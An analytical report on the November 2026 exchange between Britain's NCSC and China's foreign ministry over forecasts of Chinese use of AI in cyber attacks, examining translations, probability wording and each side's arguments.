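# China's rejection of British warnings about Chinese use of AI in cyber attacks, November 2026

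## The exchange of November 2026 and the terms it turns on

In November 2026 the British and Chinese governments disagreed in public about whether China will use artificial intelligence to hack British targets. The dispute began on Tuesday 3 November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in its Annual Review 2026 that China, Russia and other states were highly likely to use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028. The next day Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the claims speculative and unsupported, and accused Britain of using hacking allegations as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI. Mao's whole answer is about 130 words in English, so much depends on single phrases, some of which changed in translation.

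### The two institutions

The NCSC is the public-facing part of GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), Britain's signals intelligence agency, whose main business is intercepting foreign communications. It advises companies, public bodies and households on computer security and helps victims after serious attacks. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an NCSC assessment of May 2025, describes its material as a mixture of classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. A reader may therefore get an NCSC judgement without the evidence for it, which is relevant to Beijing's complaint that there is no evidence. The NCSC's Annual Review covers its work and the threats it sees, and the 2026 edition deals with the twelve months to 31 August.

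Mao Ning spoke at the foreign ministry's regular press conference in Beijing, where a spokesperson answers reporters' questions about the news on behalf of the government. The ministry publishes a transcript. These answers are official policy, but they rank below a formal written statement. The ministry does not have to raise a subject itself if a reporter will ask about it.

### From the Annual Review to the reply

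The British warning followed earlier ones in June 2026. That month the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued an alert that AI would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance wrote, in a line that *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quoted on the day of the Annual Review. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had also already used the date 2028 that June, when he forecast that hackers would turn AI on known flaws in ageing technology.

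A Reuters report on the Annual Review was online in The Straits Times by 12:07 a.m. London time on 3 November, under the title *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). It included advance extracts from the speech Horne was to give at the review's launch later that day. Much of what Reuters quoted concerned Britain's own failings. Horne blamed organisations that had spent decades "doing tech on the cheap", and expected incidents to rise "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and use old weaknesses at scale. The report also mentioned Russia and Iran. On China, Horne was to say that it highly likely had the intent to use AI against British infrastructure, that it was the state best positioned to do so, and that its activity was the "most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge the UK faces".

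The first Chinese response came from the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid published in Chinese and English, which posted Guo and Li (2026), *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, at 22:58 on 3 November. Guo and Li took their account of the review largely from the British press, citing the Guardian and the Independent. For a rebuttal, they went to Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy, who dismissed the British claims as grandstanding and said Western countries were the ones turning AI into a weapon.

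The ministry followed on the afternoon of 4 November. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 4, 2026* (2026), places the exchange sixth and last that day, after questions on a climate summit, the American midterm elections and the Middle East. Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster, asked the question, which was slightly garbled. It gave 3 October as the Annual Review's publication date and named only China, though the NCSC's forecast had covered several states. The English version also merged two British claims. It described China's *future* use of AI as the "most sophisticated and sustained" challenge to Britain, but Horne had applied those words to what Chinese hackers are already doing. Mao corrected none of this and began by saying that China had noted "the relevant reports", where the Chinese word,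 报道, means news reports. On its face, then, she was responding to press accounts of the Annual Review and not to its text.

Later coverage added new errors. Deeb (2026), writing for the Syrian state news agency in *China rejects UK claims over potential use of AI in cyberattacks*, dated Mao's remarks to Thursday 5 November, but the transcript and Chinese state media both date them to Wednesday 4 November.

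### "Serious concern" or "grave concern"

Mao's opening complaint appeared in English in two versions. The Global Times used "serious concern" in *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026), published at 16:28. Four hours later, the state news agency Xinhua used "grave concern" in *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026), as does the ministry's transcript. Both translate 严重关切 (*yánzhòng guānqiè*), which is in the headline of Xinhua's Chinese report by 孙 and 马 (2026), *外交部：对英方使用推测性语言抹黑中国表示严重关切*. Beijing had not raised its tone during the evening, although "grave" sounds heavier, because 严重 can mean either "serious" or "grave". Xinhua's Russian service used the equivalent of "serious" in *Китай выражает серьезную озабоченность в связи с бездоказательными обвинениями со стороны Великобритании* (2026).

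Other differences between the versions are larger. The fullest Chinese text of the answer is in 赵 (2026), *外交部：英方借“黑客攻击”的“旧瓶”，装打压中国人工智能发展的“新酒”，这种错误做法无助于增进中英互信*, a report for the Global Times' Chinese website. The table shows four phrases from that text beside the two English versions.

| Chinese | Close translation | Foreign ministry's English | Global Times' English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 严重关切 | serious (or grave) concern | "grave concern" | "serious concern" |
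| 使用推测性语言抹黑中国 | using speculative language to smear China | "wanton speculative accusation" | "speculative language to smear China" |
| 借“黑客攻击”的“旧瓶”，装……“新酒” | filling the "old bottle" of "hacker attacks" with "new wine" | "rehashing hacking allegations as a pretext" | keeps the bottle and the wine |
| 人工智能安全治理 | governance of AI safety (or security) | "AI security governance" | "AI safety governance" |

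The ministry's translators left out the references to a smear and to wine, and added "wanton", which has no counterpart in the Chinese. The last row is important because Chinese has one word, 安全, for both safety and security. English-speaking specialists usually separate the two. AI safety is about harm that systems cause through their own faults or behaviour, and AI security is about protecting systems from attackers and misuse. In Chinese, Mao's warning that Britain was damaging its credibility in this field could refer to cooperation on either, so each translator had to choose one.

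In Chinese diplomatic usage, 严重关切 is a real complaint, though some way short of the strongest wording. No official scale ranks such phrases, but spokespersons who want to go further express "strong dissatisfaction" and "firm opposition", or announce that China has made "solemn representations", meaning a formal protest to the other government. Mao used none of these on 4 November. The expression of concern was fairly routine, and the harshest part of the answer was the charge about Britain's motives.

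### Hacking terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker can use to get in, and an *exploit* is code written to take advantage of it. The NCSC separates known vulnerabilities, which the maker has issued a fix for, from "zero-days", which have no fix. The two call for different skills. An attacker using a known vulnerability only needs to find a machine whose owner has not installed the update, and there are always many of those, but a zero-day has to be discovered first. Martin reported Horne as saying that the volunteers and companies who maintain Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in a single month.

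*Ransomware* is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. Criminals carry out most ransomware attacks, so the NCSC's ransomware forecast, which got many of the headlines, should be read separately from its forecast about states. The agency expects an attack with AI-powered malware on *critical national infrastructure*, the facilities and services a country cannot do without. Guo and Li, following the Guardian, list energy, transport, defence, food, health and finance among the sectors. As The Straits Times reports it, the agency does not attribute the expected attack to China or anyone else. The NCSC made a separate forecast about China, which is the one Mao had to answer. The agency uses the phrase *AI cyber* for the use of AI in cyber operations generally, whoever built the AI.

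*Attribution* is the judgement that a particular state, group or person carried out an attack. Investigators usually begin by linking the intrusion to a group they already track, comparing the malicious code, the servers that controlled it, the intruders' working hours and the choice of victims with those seen in earlier attacks. Connecting that group to a government is a further step, and often a harder one, since many *state-linked groups* are private contractors who work for an intelligence service or under its direction. At this stage governments tend to rely on intelligence that they will not publish for fear of revealing how they got it, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether an attribution is correct.

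The distinction between spying on a network and preparing to disrupt it matters throughout the dispute. A spy breaks in to copy material such as emails, designs or travel records, and wants the network to keep working. Someone preparing for disruption breaks in and keeps access so they can cut the power or stop the trains in a later crisis. Both may break in the same way, with a stolen password or through an unpatched machine, so they differ mostly in their target and in what they do next. A waterworks control system holds few secrets worth stealing, so an intruder who stays there quietly for a year suggests preparation for disruption. But this is an inference about intent, and it is weaker evidence of planned disruption than a copied file is of spying. Most governments spy and expect others to spy on them. Far fewer would accept a foreign service inside the controls of their electricity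 grid, which is why Horne's reference to operations *against* infrastructure was a more serious charge than espionage.

### What "highly likely" means

British intelligence analysts use a *probability yardstick*, a scale that ties each expression of probability to a range of percentages, so that "likely" means the same thing in every paper a minister reads. The scale belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets standards for analysts across the British government, and the NCSC applies it to every assessment, judgement or prediction it makes. The ranges below are the standard published ones and are approximate. The examples are shortened from the NCSC's assessment of May 2025.

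| Expression | Probability | What the NCSC applied it to in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Every defender having access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | (not used) |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag |
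| Likely, or probable | 55–75% | Capable open-source models making it easier to build similar models and tools |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | More use of AI by criminals by 2027 |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Even less time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation |

"Highly likely" is a strong claim, but if the NCSC's analysts estimate probabilities accurately, between one and two in every ten judgements they describe this way will be wrong. The yardstick expresses how probable a judgement is, not the quality of the evidence behind it, and it has no band for comparisons such as "best positioned".

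That week's coverage and publicity kept very little of this precision. Reuters reported the ransomware forecast as "highly likely", but the Global Times wrote that AI would "probably" bring it about, and the headline of Constantin (2026), *NCSC annual review*, for the technology site The Next Web, used "likely". Both words belong one band lower on the yardstick, at 55 to 75 per cent. The forecast about China changed in similar ways. "Highly likely" became 极有可能, an ordinary Chinese expression for something very probable, with no percentages attached, and Deeb wrote only that China "could" be using AI routinely by 2028, a word that fits almost any probability above zero. The full title of the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", with no indication of probability.

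## What Britain's cyber agency said about China and AI

The NCSC made its case in the Annual Review, in a separate assessment of AI and hacking, and in the speech with which Horne launched the review. Much of the press ran the main points together into one warning. There were four claims about AI, China or both, and they differ in subject and in how sure the agency was:

- China's cyber activity is the most sophisticated and sustained challenge that Britain faces.
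- By 2028 China, Russia and other states will highly likely use AI cyber routinely.
- China highly likely has the intent to use AI against British critical national infrastructure, and is the state best positioned to do so.
- By 2028 AI-powered malware will highly likely feature in a ransomware attack on that infrastructure.

The claim about sophistication describes what Chinese hackers do now and does not depend on AI. The claim about intent is a judgement of what a government wants today, and it includes a ranking. The claims about routine use and ransomware are forecasts. The ransomware forecast names no attacker, so it could apply to a criminal gang as well as a state. None of the four is a forecast that China will attack British infrastructure with AI, although a hurried reader of the coverage could easily think the NCSC had made one.

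### The case against China

The NCSC's claims about China support an argument that needs fairly modest assumptions, starting with China's skill. At the NCSC's annual conference in Glasgow in April 2026, Horne credited China's military and intelligence agencies with an "eye-watering level of sophistication", according to The Record, a cyber security news site. In the NCSC's account, China stands out for its competence and persistence. Constantin reports that the Annual Review describes Russia as the most audacious threat and cites Iran-linked groups for indiscriminate disruption.

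AI also helps competent attackers. The blog The IT Nerd (2026), in a post on the review titled *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*, lists the stages of an attack that the NCSC thinks AI is speeding up: reconnaissance (finding out what machines and staff a target has), social engineering (tricking people into handing over passwords or access), finding vulnerabilities, and writing exploits. The last two matter most in the race between attackers and system administrators. When a software maker issues a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out where the flaw was. If turning that knowledge into an exploit takes an afternoon instead of a month, an attacker can strike before even most careful organisations have installed the update. Britain's allies take a similar view. The Five Eyes statement of 22 June 2026, which the law firm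 Mishcon de Reya summarises in *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), said that AI was already making intrusions more efficient.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Its forecast of routine use therefore doesn't depend on Beijing becoming more hostile, only on a state that already hacks well adopting a tool that makes hacking more efficient. Rejecting the forecast would mean believing that China does not hack on any significant scale, that AI is of little use to hackers, or that Chinese agencies will pass up a useful tool. The second and third are hard to believe. Beijing has always maintained something like the first, but that is a dispute about past hacking more than about AI.

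The claim about infrastructure needs more evidence, because a state can spy constantly without wanting to disrupt essential services. Horne gave some support for it in a June 2026 lecture at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, published by the technology news site IT Pro, quotes him as saying, "We know that adversaries are prepositioning today." Prepositioning means breaking in early and keeping access for a later crisis, and Horne spoke of footholds in technology on which other things depend. But he was referring to Russia, China and Iran, not to China alone. The NCSC offered judgements about China's intent and positioning, but the Annual Review's case study of an attack on a power system is about Russia. Constantin reports that Britain and the EU blamed a unit of the FSB, Russia's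 security service, for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off 500,000 people if it had worked.

Horne's sentence on this point, which The Straits Times carried in full, begins "We know that China highly likely has the intent". This is contradictory, because "highly likely" implies that the NCSC is not certain. Presumably Horne meant that the agency's analysts had reached that judgement and were confident in it, but a listener hears "we know" first. "Highly likely" also applies only to the intent. Horne stated the ranking, "best positioned", without giving a probability or criteria. My guess is that the criteria include skilled hackers, patience and a large domestic AI industry.

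The word "intent" is also ambiguous. Horne's wording could describe a government that wants to be able to use AI against infrastructure in a war, for example to stop a port's cranes, but has no plan to do so this year. It could also describe a government that means to do so at the first convenient moment. The charge is serious on either reading, but only the second would make a peacetime attack probable.

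The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which assesses current trends and makes projections to 2028, presumably gives the fuller reasoning. Like the agency's earlier work, it draws partly on classified intelligence.

### Old methods and cheap technology

The NCSC expects attackers to use AI more to improve and scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities, according to the Associated Press story carried in ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). The agency's figures on how attackers get in are consistent with this. Constantin reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: attackers exploited an internet-facing application, sent a phishing message, misused a valid account, or exploited a remote-access service. All four methods take less effort with AI,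 though none requires it.

The NCSC was judging where most of the harm will come from, not the limits of what AI can do. According to the same Associated Press story, governments and companies were rushing out security updates in the last week of October because researchers using AI had found two new critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The NCSC's judgement is still plausible, since an attacker has little reason to use a newly discovered flaw against an organisation that has not installed last year's updates.

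The forecast of routine use is also compatible with Chinese officers still choosing the targets, reading the stolen files and deciding when to stop. Constantin quotes the NCSC as "almost certain" that AI will act as a force multiplier, a military term for something that makes an existing force more effective. If so, a practised intelligence unit with a list of targets and years of notes on their networks should gain more than a beginner with the same software, and adoption would probably be uneven among states as well as criminals. This also fits the agency's view in May 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027.

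Horne put most of the blame on British organisations. The published text, *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (2026), opens with a woman running down the stairs of a Tube station. She discovers her partner's affair and changes her life only if she catches the train and gets home early. The story suits a warning meant to change what listeners do. According to The Straits Times, Horne told leaders that if they fail to act, they will have to explain why they recognised the danger and still chose badly. ABC News reports that he listed physical processes that now run on computers, from electricity switching and sluice gates to the refrigeration controls that hackers had attacked in French supermarkets in October. The NCSC recommended ordinary remedies: keeping devices up to date, limiting administrator access and backing up important files. These work against both Chinese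 intelligence officers and teenage extortionists, so for most of the intended audience it made little practical difference who was attacking.

The ransomware forecast is also less dramatic than its headlines. Critical national infrastructure includes food and health, and an attack counts even if defenders stop it halfway. The forecast would arguably come true if a gang used AI-written malware to lock the files of one regional food distributor for a day. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, RUSI's account of the lecture it hosted, reported Horne's June forecast about ageing technology as only "likely". That forecast did not name China either.

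### What "highly likely" leaves open

A single judgement at "highly likely", or 80 to 90 per cent, already allows for some error. Readers tend to put several such judgements together, and then the label no longer fits. Consider the two that concern China: that it will be among the states using AI cyber routinely by 2028, and that it has the intent to use AI against infrastructure. Suppose for the moment that they are independent, meaning that the truth of one gives no information about the other. The chance that both are right is then the product of the two probabilities:

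- at the low end, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- at the high end, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both hold is 64 to 81 per cent, which is mostly within the "likely" range. Adding the ransomware forecast, on the same assumption, lowers the chance that all three hold to between 51 and 73 per cent. Writing that China "highly likely" both intends to attack infrastructure with AI and will be using AI routinely by 2028 therefore claims more than the NCSC did, even if the wording of each judgement is unchanged.

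The two judgements are surely not independent, because a government that means to use AI against power stations has more reason to use it in everyday operations. Suppose both probabilities are 85 per cent, and that routine use has a 90 per cent chance if China has the intent and a 57 per cent chance if it does not. (The 90 and 57 per cent figures are invented for this example.) Routine use still has an 85 per cent chance overall, because 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.57 ≈ 0.85. The chance of both is 0.85 × 0.90, or about 77 per cent, compared with 72 per cent if the judgements were independent. The connection raises the chance that both are true, but that chance stays below 85 per cent unless one guarantees the other.

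On the yardstick, "probably" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance, while "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent. The gap widens when judgements combine. Two independent "highly likely" judgements have a 64 to 81 per cent chance of both being right, compared with 30 to 56 per cent for two "probably" judgements.

The document under discussion gives words such as "probably" fixed values, so a reader who looks them up there gets the wrong number if a journalist has used them more loosely. Journalists have no duty to follow an intelligence agency's scale, and in ordinary English "probably" can cover 85 per cent. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, wrote that infrastructure was "likely" to suffer repeated AI-powered attacks, "probably" from Russia, China and other hostile states. This wording lowers the probability, turns one ransomware attack into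 a series, and attributes the attacks to states, although the NCSC's forecast named no attacker. ABC News used three degrees of certainty on one page. In its headline, Britain's cyber chief says that the country "will" face AI attacks on infrastructure. The line beneath has "is likely to", and a later passage states without qualification that Russia and China "will routinely use AI". The Reuters story in The Straits Times opens by calling China "likely the best equipped" for such operations, which adds a probability to the one judgement that Horne had given without any.

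### What would count as "routinely"

In the sentence that Constantin quotes, the NCSC wrote that states "will routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals". Whether that forecast comes true depends heavily on how much AI, in how many operations, counts as "routinely".

Read loosely, the NCSC's forecast requires very little. A hacking unit whose staff use a chatbot every morning to turn their phishing emails into natural English would meet it, because they routinely use AI in cyber operations. On that reading the forecast is close to certain, and "highly likely" understates the probability. On a strict reading, AI systems would find the flaw, write the exploit and move through the victim's network in most of a state's operations, with people doing little beyond choosing targets. Giving that a probability of 80 to 90 per cent within two years would be bold, and it would not fit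 well with the description of AI as a force multiplier. The NCSC probably meant something in between, such as AI being a normal part of the toolkit at several stages of an attack. The phrase about geopolitical goals narrows the meaning a little, since it suggests operations that matter to the state and excludes odd experiments by individual hackers.

"By 2028" is also imprecise. It could mean either before the year begins (about fourteen months after the review came out) or before it ends. The NCSC used "within two years" in its press release headline, which points to late 2028.

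A checkable forecast would need a threshold, such as investigators finding signs of AI in more than half of the intrusions they attribute to a given state's groups during 2028. Even then, counting would be difficult, because investigators usually cannot tell from an email or a piece of code who or what wrote it. Good English in a phishing message does not prove that AI wrote it. The forecast could come true without any public sign, and the NCSC could declare it fulfilled on secret evidence. These problems do not make the judgement unreasonable, but they do make the word "routinely" a poor basis for a public dispute.

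### How the wording changed on the way to Beijing

Phoenix TV put these claims to Mao Ning, the Chinese government's spokesperson, in a question on 4 November. The table compares the British wording with the question as reported by Xinhua in Chinese and the Global Times in English.

| | NCSC and Horne | The question in Xinhua's Chinese report | The question in the Global Times |
|---|---|---|---|
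| Which states | China, Russia and others | China | China |
| How often | "routinely" | 频繁 (frequently) | "frequently" |
| Doing what | using "AI cyber" for geopolitical goals | using AI for hacking operations | using AI for hacking operations |
| What is "most sophisticated and sustained" | China's present activity | China, or its future use of AI (the grammar allows both) | China |
| Intent and position to strike infrastructure | stated by Horne | absent | absent |

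Leaving out Russia and the other states changed the tone more than the logic. If it is 80 to 90 per cent likely that China, Russia and other states will all use AI routinely, it is at least as likely that China will, since China is one of them. But naming only China turned a general expectation about how governments will behave into an accusation against one of them.

"Frequently" also differs slightly from "routinely". A service that mounts four operations a year and uses AI in each uses it routinely but not very frequently. If one team sends thousands of AI-written emails, that team uses AI frequently, though the rest of its service may never use it. Xinhua's English report restored "routinely" and the NCSC's term "AI-cyber", so the difference appears only in the Chinese.

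Joining the claims about present sophistication and future AI use matters more. In Chinese, the second half of the question has no subject of its own, so a reader can supply either China or the hacking that China will do. The Global Times made China the subject, which keeps the two claims separate. Xinhua's English report, like the ministry's transcript, merges them with the words "which represents". This affects Mao's reply because she called the British language speculative. That word fairly describes any forecast, though it hardly refutes one. It does not fit the claim that Chinese hackers are already Britain's most capable opponents, which, true or false, rests on what has already happened. When the two claims are merged, "speculative" seems to dismiss both.

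Horne had already linked the ranking to a statement about AI, though not the same statement as the question did. His sentence on infrastructure ended "with their activity representing the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge". A reporter working quickly from the speech could understandably have read it all as one claim.

Phoenix TV's question also omitted the gravest charge, since it was about hacking in general and did not mention infrastructure or intent. The charge was known in Beijing in some form, because Guo and Li had put "China best placed to launch AI-powered cyberattacks on Britain" in the first sentence of their report the evening before. Mao did not bring it up, and the question did not require an answer to it.

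The headlines left out even more. The title of 周's (2026) Beijing Daily report, *英方称中国未来“极有可能”利用AI开展黑客行动，外交部驳斥*, means roughly "Britain says China is 'highly likely' to use AI for hacking in future; foreign ministry rebuts". It omits the date and the word "frequently", both of which appear in the question in the body of the article. Without them, the claim is only that China will at some time use AI to hack, which no event could prove wrong, and a reader who saw only the title would have good reason to find it speculative.

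The Global Times changed the subject from the Chinese state's use of AI to Chinese AI itself. Its headline refers to British claims "regarding Chinese AI", and its opening sentence to a cyber threat posed by China's artificial intelligence. The NCSC's claims were about the Chinese state using AI, whoever built it. Its forecast covers a Chinese intelligence officer who writes an exploit with an American model, but not a British accountant who drafts letters with a Chinese model or the company that made that model. The question to Mao had already shifted attention to Chinese technology by attributing to the NCSC the remark that China is a major power in AI technology. This may well be part of what Horne meant by "best positioned", but it does not imply that Chinese AI products are dangerous. Mao's charge that Britain wants to suppress China's AI development is much easier to make if Britain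 has warned the public about Chinese AI rather than Chinese hackers.

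## China's case against the warning

On 4 November Mao Ning said that Britain had accused China in speculative language and without evidence, and that it had spent years politicising cyber security. She said it was now reusing old hacking charges as a pretext for holding back Chinese AI. In her view, this behaviour would not build trust between the two countries and would damage Britain's credibility in international work on AI safety. She said China sees AI-related hacking as a problem shared by every country and wants new UN rules to deal with it. It also wants AI to develop openly and for good ends while staying, in Xinhua's English, "safe, reliable and controllable".

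Mao did not deny that Chinese agencies use AI to hack, or promise that they never will. Eleven months earlier, after Britain imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies, her colleague Guo Jiakun had opened a similar answer with a general denial. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the UK’s Sanctions on Two China-based Companies* (2025) records Guo telling reporters that China "stands against hacking" and fights it under the law, then accusing Britain of "political manipulation under the pretext of cybersecurity". Mao repeated the accusation that Britain was using a pretext, but left out the denial. This may mean nothing, since spokespersons vary their lines and a denial about 2028 would be of little use. But without it, her answer is almost entirely about how good Britain's grounds are and why it spoke.

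Britain's motive and the accuracy of its warning are more separate than Mao made them sound. An agency with a political motive can still be right about the hacking, and sincerity doesn't guarantee good evidence. Even if Britain did want to hold back Chinese AI, that wouldn't make routine Chinese use of AI in cyber attacks by 2028 any less likely. Such a motive would matter, though, to readers who take the NCSC's word for what its classified sources contain.

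### "Speculative" and "without evidence"

Like any forecast, the NCSC's is speculative. The agency can reply that its probability words have fixed values, but that gives readers no reason to think the right figure is 85 per cent rather than 60. "Without evidence" is therefore the stronger part of Mao's complaint. A forecaster cannot prove a forecast in advance but can publish the grounds for it, including the cases it starts from, its assumptions about how fast the tools will improve, and what would count against it.

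British officials publicly supported the warning by pointing to a surge in security fixes, which they took as a sign that AI now finds flaws much faster than people did. According to Martin, however, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is probably the best support for Mao's word "speculative" in the coverage of the review, because Horne was warning of an unprecedented rise in incidents when the visible rise was in fixes. Exploitation may take longer to show up, since a software maker announces a fix on a known day, whereas a victim may discover a break-in months later or never. Attackers also need time to fit a new tool into their work. These delays could explain why experts had not seen a rise in exploitation, but they are not evidence that one had occurred.

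The need to protect intelligence sources explains some of the NCSC's silence, but it explains this better for some claims than for others. The forecast of routine use rests on modest assumptions and depends on almost no secret information. Outsiders can rarely observe intent, however, and the NCSC has published little to support its judgement that China intends to use AI against British infrastructure. The NCSC would have found it hardest to meet a demand for evidence on this point, which Mao's answer did not address.

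Governments can also describe a case without revealing how they learned of it. When Britain imposed sanctions in December 2025, it named the two companies, so outsiders could investigate details such as their owners, contracts and staff. An anonymised account of a single intrusion in which Chinese state hackers used AI would do more to answer Mao than any probability word.

Beijing does not always meet the standard it set for London. In March 2026, a reporter from Shenzhen TV asked Mao about reports that the US Department of War was talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids and other networks, to find flaws it could exploit in a conflict. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), Mao called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace"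 and said it had been attacking and pre-positioning in Chinese critical infrastructure "even before the development of AI". She offered no evidence in that answer. The reports concerned talks about future tools, and the reporter quoted only one person, who was anonymous. It is hard to see why this would be enough for an accusation in March when a named agency's forecast was too speculative to discuss in November.

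Chinese authorities have published much more at other times. In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, and listed tools that it said the intruders had used. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of attacking the computer systems of that year's Asian Winter Games. Outsiders have to trust Chinese investigators for the link to the NSA, much as they have to trust British ones for links to Chinese intelligence. But these accusations contain details of past events that people can examine, so China could fairly ask Britain for similar details about past events, though not about predictions for 2028.

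### The right to a deterrent

Mao left Western hacking out of her answer. Xiao Xinguang, the chief software architect at Antiy, had put it at the centre of the case the evening before. In Guo and Li's report, Xiao says that Western countries, and not China, have "spared no effort in advancing the weaponization of super intelligent AI". The West's aim, in this account, is to stay able to attack other nations with AI at any time while refusing its targets "the right to build their own deterrent and countermeasure capabilities". Xiao is not a neutral expert. Antiy sells security products, and Xiao has been a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a body that advises the party leadership. But the argument has more structure than Mao's, and it goes roughly as follows:

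1. Western states are building AI tools for attacking other countries' networks.
2. A country that faces such tools may build its own in order to deter their use.
3. The NCSC and agencies like it present that building as a threat.
4. Their warnings therefore help the West to keep an advantage that it has no right to.

The second premise is reasonable, and most governments with armed forces believe something like it, but it is a problem for Mao. If Western AI weapons give China a reason and a right to build a deterrent, China will presumably build one, and its agencies will be using AI in cyber operations by 2028. Anyone whom Xiao persuades should therefore think the NCSC's forecast more likely to come true. Xiao and Mao can both be right only if the forecast is probably correct despite lacking evidence, or if China can have a deterrent without accessing foreign networks.

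The second possibility is hard to arrange. A missile can deter without being launched because the other side knows roughly what it would do. A cyber weapon relies on flaws in particular systems, and an update may remove those flaws at any time. A service that wanted to be able to threaten Britain's electricity supply in a crisis would have to break in beforehand, stay in, and keep checking that its access still worked. To British defenders, this would look the same as the prepositioning that Horne described in June, whatever the service called it. Xiao could correctly answer that "countermeasures" includes purely defensive tools, such as AI that finds flaws in a country's own software, but nobody in London has objected to those.

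The fourth step is weak for a different reason, which is that an annual review cannot deny China anything. Xiao would have a better argument about access to the models. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had limited Mythos to around 40 organisations, only twelve of which it had named, because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for a wider release. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) says that the company extended access in June to roughly 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, after its partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws.

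Suppose one of those flaws is in a database program that hospitals around the world use. If the finder tells the maker, hospitals in Chengdu and Leeds both get the fix. But if an intelligence agency finds the flaw and keeps it secret, the hospital in Chengdu stays exposed and has no way of knowing. Chinese officials cannot tell from outside how often each happens, and they have some reason to resent that a foreign company decides who gets to look for flaws first. The grievance is fair, but it concerns an American company and American agencies and has little to do with the NCSC's forecast.

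Xiao also called it logically incoherent for Western institutions to discover what AI can do in hacking and then "sling mud" at China. But it is coherent to discover a danger and then warn about who might exploit it. A laboratory that discovers that a common chemical is explosive can reasonably warn that other people could use it, including people who have not yet done so. Xiao's objection would be reasonable if the laboratory were also making bombs while condemning bombs in general, so its strength depends largely on whether his first premise is true.

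### American and British offensive operations

Guo and Li rely mainly on a Financial Times report of June 2026 for that premise. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* gives a longer account of the same story. People familiar with the arrangement told the Financial Times that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help adapt it. These sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting in active operations. They expected the model to be useful for "infiltrating the networks of nations such as China or Iran". Guo and Li report all this fairly, including the uncertainty about active operations.

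The Financial Times report's sourcing is decent but anonymous. Two people had already told Axios in April that the NSA was using Mythos, though it was unclear how, and most other organizations with access were using it to scan their own systems for weaknesses. The Financial Times added that the NSA's purpose was offensive, which is the part that matters to Xiao. According to WinBuzzer, neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement. Readers who consider the NCSC's unpublished intelligence too thin to count can't put much weight on this report either. The report is still quite believable, because breaking into foreign networks is a large part of the NSA's job and it would be odd for the agency to ignore such a good tool.

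"Spared no effort" is harder to defend. According to Tom's Hardware, the American defence department and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 over a $200 million contract. The administration wanted permission to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused because it objected to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March the administration labelled the company a supply chain risk, a step it had never taken against an American firm, and Anthropic sued. A country sparing no effort would be unlikely to blacklist the maker of its best hacking model. Xiao could correctly point out that Anthropic's objections apparently did not extend to hacking foreign networks, since its engineers were reportedly inside the NSA three months later.

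Tom's Hardware attributes the NSA's interest to the need for an early advantage, since America's adversaries will surely use such models too. The anonymous American in the March question to Mao said much the same, calling the plans "a response to what's coming out of China". Xiao makes the same argument for a Chinese deterrent, with the countries reversed. Each side can cite the other's probable behaviour as its reason for going ahead, so both forecasts are more likely to come true and neither side's claim to innocence is very convincing.

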